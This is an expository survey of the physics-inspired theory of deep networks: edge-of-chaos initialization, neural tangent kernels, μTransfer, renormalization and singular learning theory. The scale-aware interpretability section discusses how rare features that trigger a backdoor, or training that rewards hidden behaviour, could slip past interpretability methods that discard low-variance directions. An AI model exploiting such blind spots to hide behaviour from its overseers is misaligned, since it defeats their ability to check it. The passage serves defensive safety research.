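If a deep network's random starting weights are too small or too large, it may fail to learn. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, used mean-field theory to calculate what happens to a signal on its way through such a network. They gave each weight a variance of σ_w²/N and each bias a variance of σ_b². The input to a unit is then a sum of many independent random terms, so it follows a Gaussian distribution, and only its variance q matters. From one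 layer to the next, q changes as

qₗ₊₁ = σ_w² ⟨φ(√qₗ z)²⟩ + σ_b²

where φ is the function that each unit applies, z is a Gaussian random number with variance 1, and the brackets mean an average over z. When φ is tanh, q often settles at a steady value q* within four layers. The formula closely matched simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer.

A useful network must also keep different inputs apart. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by

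χ = σ_w² ⟨φ′(√q* z)²⟩

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If χ is 0.9, 100 layers shrink the squared distance to about 0.00003 of its original value, and the network gives almost the same output for every input. If χ is greater than 1, small differences grow until similar inputs look unrelated. Physicists call the first case ordered and the second chaotic, and the boundary at χ = 1 is the edge of chaos.

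Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that the same number affects training. The gradient travels backward through the layers, and each layer multiplies the gradient's average squared size by χ. In an ordered network the gradient vanishes before it reaches the early layers, and in a chaotic one it explodes. Schoenholz and colleagues observed both effects in random networks with 240 layers.

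Schoenholz and colleagues also predicted how deep a trainable network could be. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a characteristic depth ξ = −1/ln χ, which is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and 99.5 at χ = 0.99. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ. They could not explain the factor of six, but it held for both datasets and for two training methods. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, removes the edge of chaos because two copies of the same input no longer stay identical as they pass through the network. Switching off 1 percent of the units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers.

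These experiments tested whether a network could fit its training data. The networks that succeeded still classified only 55 percent of new photographs correctly. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that starting at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best training. Many modern networks also have normalization layers, which rescale signals, and skip connections, which carry them past a layer unchanged. Both make the starting weights matter less.

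ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, which removes half of the mean square, so in a ReLU network without biases the recursion multiplies q by σ_w²/2 at each layer. The signal keeps its size only if σ_w² = 2, which means a weight variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. With a variance of 1 divided by that number, q would shrink a billionfold in 30 layers. Kaiming He and three other computer scientists at Microsoft had already derived this rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). Schoenholz and colleagues excluded ReLU from their framework because its output has no upper limit. The mean-field papers mainly added the calculation for pairs of inputs.

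### The neural tangent kernel

Three mathematicians, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler, extended the infinite-width limit to training in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). The first step is to replace the network's output f with a straight-line approximation around its starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The approximation is linear in the parameters, but it can still be a complicated function of the input x. Its behavior during training depends on the neural tangent kernel,

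K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for x. If the loss is the squared error and the steps are small, the output changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −η Σ K(x, xₐ)(f(xₐ) − yₐ)

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the training examples xₐ and their targets yₐ. This equation has an exact solution. For a single training example x₁ with target 1, and a network that initially outputs 0, the final output for a new input x is K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁). An input whose kernel value is half as large gets an output of 0.5. With many examples, the solution is kernel regression, a much older statistical method.

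In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, and the equation is only approximate. Jacot and his coauthors proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed limit and stays there throughout any finite training time, a result summarized in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019).

In a network with one hidden layer, for example, the output is the sum of N hidden units' contributions, multiplied by 1/√N to keep the total at a normal size. Each hidden weight therefore has a gradient of about 1/√N and moves by about that much. Each movement changes the output by about 1/√N times its size, so N movements together change the output by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. The network can therefore fit the data even though each weight hardly moves.

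Researchers can use this theory to predict how well such a network will do on new data, but the hidden units compute almost the same things after training as before. The physicist Halverson (2025) objects in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI* that the network merely interpolates between training examples with a fixed kernel, which is not learning in the usual sense. The theory also tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs, and it cannot explain the circles that Nanda and colleagues watched form in their addition network, because those features appeared during training.

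### Lazy and rich training

Multiplying the output by 1/N instead of 1/√N restores feature learning. This makes each hidden weight's gradient smaller, so the learning rate must grow with N.

| | Lazy | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the output | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to N |
| Size of the output before training | about 1 | about 1/√N |
| Movement of each hidden weight | about 1/√N | about 1 |
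| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |

Both kinds of network can fit the data, but the hidden units adapt to the data only in the rich kind. Several groups of mathematicians, statisticians and physicists found the rich limit for networks with one hidden layer in 2018, and others extended it to deeper networks by 2021.

Lénaïc Chizat, a mathematician, and his colleagues introduced the term "lazy" and showed that a network of ordinary size can train either way. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues repeated, a network of 200 ReLU units learned to imitate one with three. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three original units. With the output multiplied by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to a metal that springs back after a small force but changes its internal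 structure under a large one.

The choice of limit therefore matters for interpretability, because a lazy network's hidden features are nearly the same as they were at random initialization. Studying them would reveal little about what the network had learned.

### Corrections for finite width

Infinite width also removes the differences between one random network and another. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Radford Neal showed that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network with one hidden layer follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Halverson explains that physicists use the same mathematics to describe particles that do not interact, and that the corrections for finite width, which shrink as 1/N, act like interactions.

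In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, the physicists Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida and the mathematician Boris Hanin build an effective theory from these corrections. They start from the Gaussian case and follow how the distribution changes from layer to layer, a procedure they named after the renormalization group. Each layer adds a departure from the Gaussian of order 1/N, so after L layers the total is of order L/N, the ratio of depth to width.

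In a ReLU network with N units per layer and a weight variance of 2/N, for example, each layer multiplies the signal's mean square by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N. Over L layers, the variances add up to roughly 5L/N. With 10 layers of 1,000 units, the mean square typically differs by about 22 percent from one random network to another. With 100 layers of 100 units, it differs by a factor of about nine, so the infinite-width theory is no longer useful.

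The ratio also controls feature learning in their theory. If it is close to zero, the network behaves like a kernel method. As it grows, the kernel changes during training, but random differences between networks grow too. The best ratio lies in between, and Roberts and colleagues estimated it with information theory. That estimate is weaker evidence than a comparison of trained networks would be.

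Roberts and colleagues' calculations are for multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks of this section, and extending them to transformers remains an open problem. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss. This could be consistent with the theory, because transformers have skip connections, and Roberts and colleagues calculated that these let much deeper networks work well.

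Simulations support corrections of this kind. In a single-author preprint, *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, Caesar (2026) calculated how far finite width moves the edge of chaos. Suppose each layer multiplies a squared distance by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average over many networks stays constant, but in most networks the distance shrinks, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. A typical network therefore needs larger weights than infinite-width theory predicts. Earlier calculations missed the shift because they averaged over networks, and a few unusual networks strongly affect the average.

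For tanh units and a bias variance of 0.05, the formula raises σ_w² by about 8/N. At a width of 64, the predicted shift was 0.12 and the measured shift in simulations was 0.14. From a width of 256, the two agreed within the statistical error. The shift matters in narrow, deep networks. With 64 units per layer, the typical squared gradient fell over 96 layers to 8 percent of its original value at the infinite-width setting, but only to 83 percent at the corrected one. With another way of choosing random weights, the measured shift was 13 to 18 percent below the prediction, and Caesar could not explain the discrepancy. The training runs used only small networks and simple images.

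### Tuning large models on small ones

The most useful practical result of infinite-width theory concerns hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. In an ordinary network the best learning rate falls as width increases, so a value chosen on a small model may be too high for a large one. Repeating the search at full size is impractical because trying ten values would take ten complete training runs.

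Greg Yang, who studied mathematics, and Edward Hu wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, and asked which powers give sensible training at infinite width. Every choice that lets the network learn without training blowing up leads to either a lazy or a rich limit. They recommended the rich version in which every layer learns as much as it can without becoming unstable, and called it the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Under μP, the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider.

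In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI used this to tune small models and copy the settings to large ones, a method they called μTransfer. Their largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for settings on a model with 40 million parameters, about 168 times smaller, and the search took 7 percent as much computation as training the large model once. The resulting large model outperformed the original GPT-3 model of that size and was comparable to one with 13 billion parameters. But it also used a different method of representing word positions, so better settings may not account for the whole gain.

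The theory does not fully explain why the method works so well. It guarantees that the best settings stop changing at infinite width, but not that they are nearly constant at the widths people can test. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. Depth is less well understood than width. A network with skip connections has two sensible infinite-depth limits, one that multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/depth and one that uses 1/√depth, and theorists do not yet know which matters more.

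### A proposal for learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and 12 coauthors, including Jacot, argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, and offer five lines of evidence for it. They call the theory learning mechanics, by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics.

| Evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable cases | Networks with only linear units | Harmonic oscillator |
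| Informative limits | Infinite width | Infinitely many gas molecules |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Settings that theorists can isolate | Learning rates that transfer between widths | Reynolds number, which predicts turbulence |
| Universal behavior | Different image generators that turn the same noise into nearly the same picture | Different materials near a critical point |

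Another of their empirical laws concerns sharpness, the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. When every step uses all the training data, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops at that value, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

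The proposal sets seven requirements for a theory: it should start from first principles, be mathematical, make testable predictions, cover all of training in one picture, be intuitive, be useful, and be explicit about where it fails. No existing theory meets them all. The neural tangent kernel comes from first principles and makes accurate predictions, but it doesn't describe feature learning. Scaling laws make good predictions about real language models, but there is still no agreed derivation of their exponents.

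Much of the program relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that a finite network might be a rough approximation to an infinite one that takes less computation. Engineers similarly simulate airflow on a grid, where a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. The hypothesis would be false if finite size brought some general benefit that nothing else could provide. Nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely, and the right limit is not obvious. For example, if width goes to infinity while the amount of data stays fixed, the model no longer reproduces the scaling laws for network size.

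Simon and colleagues also answer several objections:

- Decades of work have not produced a theory. They reply that large networks are recent, that experiments are now quick, and that major sciences took decades to develop.
- Language models are too complicated. They agree that a full account is a long way off, but point out that partial theories already help developers choose settings.
- The real need is a theory of data. They think both are necessary, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems.
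- AI will solve the problem first. They expect people working with AI to make the main advances, and argue that human oversight requires a theory that people can understand.

The second reply is the strongest, because μTransfer is an example of it. The last depends partly on a forecast about AI research.

Another objection is that theories of weights and gradients are too detailed to explain a model's behavior. Simon and colleagues respond by comparing learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from psychology, where most alignment questions arise, and hope mechanistic interpretability will connect the two.

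So far the theory has done more for capabilities than for safety. Scaling laws, μTransfer and better optimizers make powerful models cheaper to train. Data attribution is a partial exception. It uses the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it, which could help researchers investigate harmful behavior. Safety researchers also need to understand superposition, but the infinite-width limit may remove it, because an infinitely wide layer would have room for every feature. Simon and colleagues want to help interpretability by giving "feature" a precise mathematical definition, but they list this as an open problem.

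## Renormalization as a model of deep networks and a tool for interpreting them

Roberts and colleagues borrowed only the name of the renormalization group, but other physicists have claimed that a deep network does something like renormalization when it combines pixels into edges and edges into objects. More recently, AI safety researchers have proposed using renormalization to decide which details of a trained network they can safely ignore.

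### Renormalizing a chain of spins

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of spins in which each spin interacts only with its two neighbors. The coupling K is the strength of that interaction divided by the temperature. Each pair of neighboring spins s and s′ contributes a factor of e^(Kss′) to the probability of a state.

One step of renormalization removes every second spin by summing over its two possible values. Suppose spin b sits between a and c. The factor that involves b is e^(Kb(a + c)), and its sum over b = +1 and b = −1 is 2 cosh(2K) if a and c agree and 2 if they differ. The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with twice the spacing and a new coupling K′, where e^(2K′) = cosh(2K). This is equivalent to

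tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

In this chain, tanh K is also the correlation between neighboring spins, the average of their product. Spins two places apart have a correlation of (tanh K)². Renormalization makes them neighbors without changing their correlation.

| Rounds | Spacing between remaining spins | Coupling | Correlation between neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
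| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Physicists call this change in the coupling a flow, and they call a value that stays the same from round to round a fixed point. The chain has two fixed points, one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite K, where they all agree. Every finite coupling flows to zero, so distant spins are almost independent at any temperature above absolute zero, and the chain has no phase transition. A two-dimensional grid has another fixed point at its transition temperature, and any small deviation from that temperature grows with each round.

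A quantity that grows in this way is called relevant, and one that shrinks is called irrelevant. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) gives an example with random images. The statistics of the images depend on a series of parameters, where y₀ controls the brightness, y₁ its slope, y₂ its curvature, and so on. Replacing each block of b × b pixels with its average multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With 2 × 2 blocks, each round quadruples y₀, leaves y₁ unchanged and divides y₂ by four, so after five rounds y₂ is about a thousandth of its original value. A few parameters are then enough to describe the images at large scales, and researchers would like to find a similarly short description of a network with billions of parameters.

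### Mehta and Schwab's mapping

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, connected renormalization with stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, the two-layer networks that Hinton had used to build deep ones. They started from a method that the physicist Leo Kadanoff had developed in the 1970s for systems where nobody can do the sums exactly. The method adds a smaller set of hidden spins h and couples them to the original spins v through an adjustable function T(v, h). Summing over the original spins gives an energy function H′ for the hidden ones:

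e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v, h) − H(v))

Here H is the energy function of the original system. Physicists adjust T to bring the free energy of the hidden spins as close as possible to that of the original spins.

A restricted Boltzmann machine also has visible units v and hidden units h, with a joint energy E(v, h). Mehta and Schwab let H(v) describe the training data, so that common examples have low energy, and set

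T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

Substituting this into Kadanoff's formula cancels H(v) and leaves the sum of e^(−E(v, h)) over v. The same sum gives the relative probabilities of the machine's hidden states, so the renormalized spins and the hidden units have the same energy function. In a stack, the hidden units of one machine are the visible units of the next, so each layer corresponds to one round of renormalization.

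The word "exact" in the title refers to this identity. Because the second equation defines T, the identity holds for any weights, even random ones, and so it cannot show what a network learns during training. The machine reproduces the data perfectly if T also satisfies what physicists call the trace condition:

Σₕ e^(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v

Neither method can achieve this in general, and the two approximate it differently. Kadanoff's method minimizes a difference in free energy, while training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the machine's distribution. Mehta and Schwab pointed out this difference themselves.

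Their evidence about training came from an experiment on a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, which they trained on samples from a 40 × 40 Ising grid slightly above its transition temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew larger from layer to layer, as they do in Kadanoff's scheme. The 25 units in the top layer were enough to reconstruct the broad pattern of a sample.

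The result was striking because the network had no information about which spins were neighbors. But Mehta and Schwab had added a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. They chose its strength to keep every unit from connecting to every other. A unit with few connections can summarize the most information by connecting to spins that tend to point the same way, and in a magnet those are neighbors. Other compression methods might find similar blocks for the same reason.

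### The dispute over the mapping

*Machine Learning for Quantum Matter*, a 2020 review, calls the 2014 paper "very influential", but Lin and Tegmark challenged it in the first draft of their paper. They argued that two systems can have the same free energy but different probability distributions. For example, suppose the faces of a fair coin each have a weight e^(−E) of 1, and the faces of a biased coin have weights of 1.8 and 0.2. Both pairs add up to 2, so the free energies are equal, but the biased coin lands on one side 90 percent of the time. In Lin and Tegmark's counterexample, even large-scale quantities such as the magnetization could be correct while the distribution of individual states was wrong. A renormalization scheme can therefore be adequate for physics without reproducing the distribution of the data.

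In *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, Schwab and Mehta (2016) agreed that matching the free energy is not enough and said they had never claimed it was. Their mapping relied on the stronger trace condition, which the counterexample violated. They also admitted that an "if and only if" sign in their original paper was a typographical error, since the trace condition implies equal free energies but not the reverse.

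In the final version of their critique, which added Rolnick as a third author, Lin and colleagues accepted the correction but not the conclusion. They argued that satisfying the trace condition is not enough to count as renormalization, because hidden units that ignore the data also satisfy it. Renormalization also requires a choice of what to preserve, they argued. To predict whether someone will burn a finger in a hot liquid, a physicist can discard the positions of some 10²³ molecules and keep the temperature. A Boltzmann machine is trained to reproduce the whole distribution, so its training does not single out a quantity to preserve.

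Schwab and Mehta were right that the counterexample left their algebra intact. The later objection is more serious because it concerns whether satisfying that algebra is enough to count as renormalization. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng reached a similar conclusion in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019). They constructed examples that satisfy the 2014 equations but neither perform renormalization nor come from a Boltzmann machine. They still thought the connection deserved further study.

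### Numerical tests on magnets

Another way to look for renormalization is to pass a spin configuration repeatedly through a trained machine, each time computing the hidden units from the visible ones and then reconstructing the visible units. *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (2018) reports that this drives configurations toward the magnet's critical temperature, whereas ordinary renormalization drives them away from it. The number of spins also stays the same from pass to pass, so it isn't clear that the procedure averages anything out.

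De Mello Koch and colleagues examined the resulting configurations more closely, using a machine with 100 visible and 81 hidden units trained on 10 × 10 grids at 60 temperatures, with 20,000 samples at each. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins should fall with their distance r as r^(−1/4), and the machine's output matched this. The correlation between local energies, which depend on whether neighboring spins agree, should fall as r^(−2), but the output did not match this. Doubling the distance cuts the first correlation by only 16 percent and the second by 75 percent, so the second mainly tests fine detail. The machine had learned the large-scale pattern of a critical magnet but not its short-range structure.

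They also compared one layer with one round of renormalization. Correlations between visible and hidden units showed the expected blocks, but the temperature changed differently than it does under renormalization. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023) compares renormalization with stacked machines in one and two dimensions and reaches a more favorable view. All of these tests used models of magnets, for which physicists already knew the right way to average.

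### The missing notion of scale

In a magnet, distance sets the scale because nearby spins interact most strongly. Photographs have a similar structure because neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors.

A network's hidden layers have no such geometry. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so the order of units within a layer has no meaning. A typical transformer also keeps the same number of activations per token from layer to layer, whereas each round of renormalization leaves fewer spins. Text has an order, but a pronoun may depend on a name several pages earlier, and attention lets a model connect the two directly. Researchers also disagree about the direction of the renormalization flow, because later layers discard some details of the input while building more elaborate features.

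*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) considers several candidates for a scale, including context length and the size of the correlations between activations. Its clearest example is the diffusion model, a type of image generator. Training adds noise to images, which hides fine textures first and overall composition last, and the network learns to reverse the process. The noise level therefore orders features from coarse to fine. Language models have no equally obvious scale, and a useful one may have to combine several candidates.

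A poor choice of simplification can make a system harder to describe. Removing every second spin works perfectly on a chain because the result is another chain. But on a two-dimensional grid, the same procedure creates new interactions between more distant spins and among groups of spins, and these multiply with each round. A poor method of simplifying a network could similarly produce features harder to understand than the original neurons.

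### Letting the data set the scale

Jessica Howard, Ro Jefferson, Anindita Maiti and Zohar Ringel found a natural scale for one kind of network in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024). They started from the Gaussian description of infinitely wide networks. Any function such a network can learn is a sum of fixed patterns, or modes, and each mode has a variance λ before training. If the network sees n examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ², it learns roughly this fraction of a mode:

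λ/(λ + σ²/n)

With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.1, a mode with λ = 0.01 is 99 percent learned, while one with λ = 0.000001 is 1 percent learned. Howard and her coauthors averaged out the modes that the network cannot learn. In the simplest case, these modes act like extra noise in the labels, with a variance equal to the sum of their λ values. Removing 50,000 modes with λ = 0.000001 would raise the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.15. The amount of data determines where to stop averaging, so the method does not require defining a distance between neurons.

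This comes closer to renormalization in physics than the 2014 mapping, because it specifies what to remove and how the remaining description changes. But the basic calculation applies to the lazy limit, where a network's features stay fixed. Corrections to the Gaussian description make the extra noise depend on the input. Extending the method to the features a language model learns would be a much larger step.

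### Scale-aware interpretability

In 2025, PIBBSS, an AI safety research organization now called Principles of Intelligence, published a roadmap for applying renormalization to interpretability. It distinguishes implicit renormalization, in which a network organizes information by scale as it learns or runs, from explicit renormalization, in which researchers simplify the trained network. The roadmap leaves open whether either could identify something as abstract as deception.

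Greenspan and colleagues developed this into a research agenda called scale-aware interpretability. A researcher would start with a set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a behavior to predict, and an acceptable error. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on that behavior, and an upper bound on the influence of the features it left out. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the strict physics sense.

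The details to average out could be directions in which activations vary little, weak modes of a kernel, or very specific features from a sparse autoencoder. Larger autoencoders often split a broad feature into narrower ones, so a feature for scientists may become separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. If a behavior depends only on whether the text is about a scientist, the broad feature should be enough to explain it.

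The guarantee they want is stronger than a good prediction on typical inputs. Let c stand for the coarse features, f for the discarded details, and X for a measure of the behavior, such as the probability that a model gives dangerous instructions. Written as a formula, the condition is

|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε

for any two settings f and f′ of the details, where ε is the acceptable error. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version is within reach and would ideally like a strict one. Existing interpretability tools, they argue, cannot guarantee anything about what they miss.

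The difference between the two versions can be large. Suppose a researcher discards 10,000 directions, each of which can change X by at most 0.001. If the changes are random and independent, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1, but the total can reach 10 if they all have the same sign. An attacker searching for a harmful input, or a training process that rewards hidden behavior, might find a combination of changes that add up in this way.

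Rare features cause a similar problem for any method that discards directions with low variance. A feature that is active with strength 1 on one input in a million has a variance of about 0.000001. Noise with a typical size of 0.01 has a variance 100 times larger. A cutoff between the two would keep the noise and discard the rare feature, even if that feature triggered a backdoor. Researchers must therefore rank features by their effect on the behavior, as Greenspan and colleagues propose, and include rare inputs when they measure that effect.

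So far the guarantee is only a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues expect it to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions, though they also think much of the existing theory is closer to producing tools for the largest models than people might expect. They acknowledge that much less has been written about explicit renormalization than about the implicit kind. Some of their examples come from real models, including diffusion models and the splitting of autoencoder features, but researchers developed those methods for other purposes. Feature splitting also doesn't limit the influence of discarded details, and OpenAI's experiment on GPT-4 showed that the details an autoencoder leaves out can matter a great deal.

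Greenspan and colleagues suggest directly testing a method by disturbing a network only along the directions the method classifies as irrelevant and measuring whether the behavior changes by more than the stated error. A single change larger than that error would disprove the claimed limit, but many smaller changes would support it only for the disturbances researchers had tried, so a worst-case guarantee would still need a proof.

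## Singular learning theory and the geometry of the loss

Researchers can also look for unimportant details in a network's parameters by finding how far the parameters can move before the loss rises. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out how this affects learning and set out the results in a 2009 book on what he called singular learning theory. AI safety researchers now use the theory to track how networks change during training and to choose training data.

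### Why standard statistics fails

Statisticians penalize models for having many parameters, because a flexible model can fit accidents in its data. A common score, the Bayesian information criterion, can be written as

nL + (d/2) log n

where n is the number of examples, L the average loss, d the number of parameters and log the natural logarithm. The model with the lowest score wins. With a million examples, each parameter adds about 6.9 to the score, so it is worth having only if it lowers the total loss by more than that.

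The derivation assumes that different parameter settings give different models, and that the loss curves upward in every direction from the best setting. Neural networks violate both assumptions. For example, a network that outputs abx computes the same function with a = 2 and b = 3 as with a = 1 and b = 6. All the settings with ab = 6 lie on a curve of constant loss, so the data constrain only one of the two directions. Larger networks have many such curves and surfaces, which may cross one another. Models that meet the assumptions are called regular, and models that violate them are called singular.

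Watanabe's result is about Bayesian learning, in which every parameter setting w starts with some prior probability. After n examples, its probability is proportional to the prior times e^(−nL(w)). This is a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as the energy and 1/n as the temperature. Adding up these values over a region of parameter space and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy F, and regions with lower free energy are more probable. Watanabe proved that for large n, under some technical conditions,

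F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, restate the formula with its smaller terms, which include a multiple of log log n. In a regular model λ is d/2, and the formula reduces to the older score. In a singular model λ can be much smaller.

### Computing the learning coefficient

The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this volume shrinks as ε decreases.

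A loss of w², with a single parameter w, is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the two intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

This also explains the second term of the free energy, λ log n, which physicists would call the entropy term. With n examples, we can hardly distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of settings that close to the minimum is proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant.

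A model with two parameters can have a learning coefficient λ of 1, 1/2 or less. For the loss u² + v², the region where the loss is below ε is a disk with area πε, so λ is 1. For (u + v)², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. The loss u²v² has two valleys that cross at the origin, where the curvature is zero in every direction. The area is proportional to √ε log(1/ε), so λ is again 1/2, although the curvature at the origin alone would suggest zero. The logarithm in the area produces the log log n term in the free energy.

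Real networks have far more complicated crossings, so Watanabe needed algebraic geometry to handle them. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates can turn any such loss, if it is smooth enough, into simple products of powers. For example, substituting u = s and v = st turns u² + v² into s²(1 + t²) and multiplies the area element by |s|. Integrating |s| up to √ε gives an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1, as before. The theory takes the prior, posterior and model score from statistics and the free energy and temperature from physics.

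Finding the right coordinates for a real network is usually impossible. Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficient for a few cases, such as deep linear networks, which apply no nonlinear function. For three-layer networks with smooth nonlinear functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper bound.

### When a more accurate solution wins

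Suppose one of two competing solutions has a loss lower by 0.01 but a coefficient higher by 5. That solution has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n.

| Examples | Gain from lower loss | Cost of higher coefficient | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | simpler |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about equal |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | more accurate |

The odds shift quite suddenly, from 100 to 1 for the simpler solution at about 3,640 examples to 100 to 1 against it at about 4,690. The crossover point is less certain than the table suggests, because the approximation leaves out smaller terms. If those terms differed by 5 between the solutions, the crossover would move by more than 500 examples.

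### Estimating the coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, developed a way to estimate λ near a trained solution w\*. Their program starts there and takes many small steps. Each step moves the parameters toward lower loss, adds random noise and pulls them back toward w\*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(average L(w) − L(w\*))

where the average runs over the visited settings and 1/(nβ) is the temperature of the noise. In physics, a ball that jiggles in a parabolic valley has an average energy of half the temperature, a result called equipartition. For a w⁴ valley it is a quarter of the temperature. Dividing the average energy by the temperature therefore recovers the 1/2 and 1/4 from before. Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where they could compare it with the known formula.

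The method can fail in several ways. If w\* is not a true minimum, the program may reach points with lower loss nearby, and the estimate can turn negative. For example, if the loss is ½(u − 0.2)² and the program starts at u = 0 with nβ = 100 and no pull, the estimate is −1.5 instead of 0.5. The estimate can also be too low because the pull is too strong. A direction in which the pull is as strong as the slope of the loss counts as 1/4 instead of 1/2.

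A weak pull causes the opposite problem. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard settings moved each weight of the language model Pythia-1B by several times its typical size. That changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the prior. Differences between estimates made with the same settings are therefore easier to trust than the individual values. The sampling is also slow, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the local volume from a few samples instead.

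### Stages of training

Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues tested the theory in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). They used a version of Anthropic's toy network with six features and two dimensions, in which the stored features form polygons. As they gave a Bayesian learner more examples, it moved from polygons with a higher loss and a lower coefficient to polygons with a lower loss and a higher coefficient. During ordinary training, the network passed through the same polygons. Its loss stayed nearly constant for a while, then dropped as the coefficient rose. These results are good evidence for the theory in this small network, where researchers can identify the competing solutions. They usually cannot do so in a language model.

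Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues extended the method to small transformers in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained one of these, a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer, for 50,000 steps. They estimated λ throughout training and placed a boundary wherever it leveled off, which gave five stages. After setting the boundaries, they examined what the model had learned in each stage.

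In the first stage, up to about step 900, the model learned which tokens commonly follow each other, and by step 6,500 it had learned longer common phrases. Over the next two stages, which ended at about step 17,000, it developed an induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The estimated coefficient rose in most stages but fell slightly in the third, so complexity does not always increase as training lowers the loss.

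Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training, instead of examining only the finished network. A refined version of the coefficient is computed by varying the weights of one attention head while the others stay fixed. In Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland describes how his group used this version to find another circuit, which handles common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent.

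### Susceptibilities

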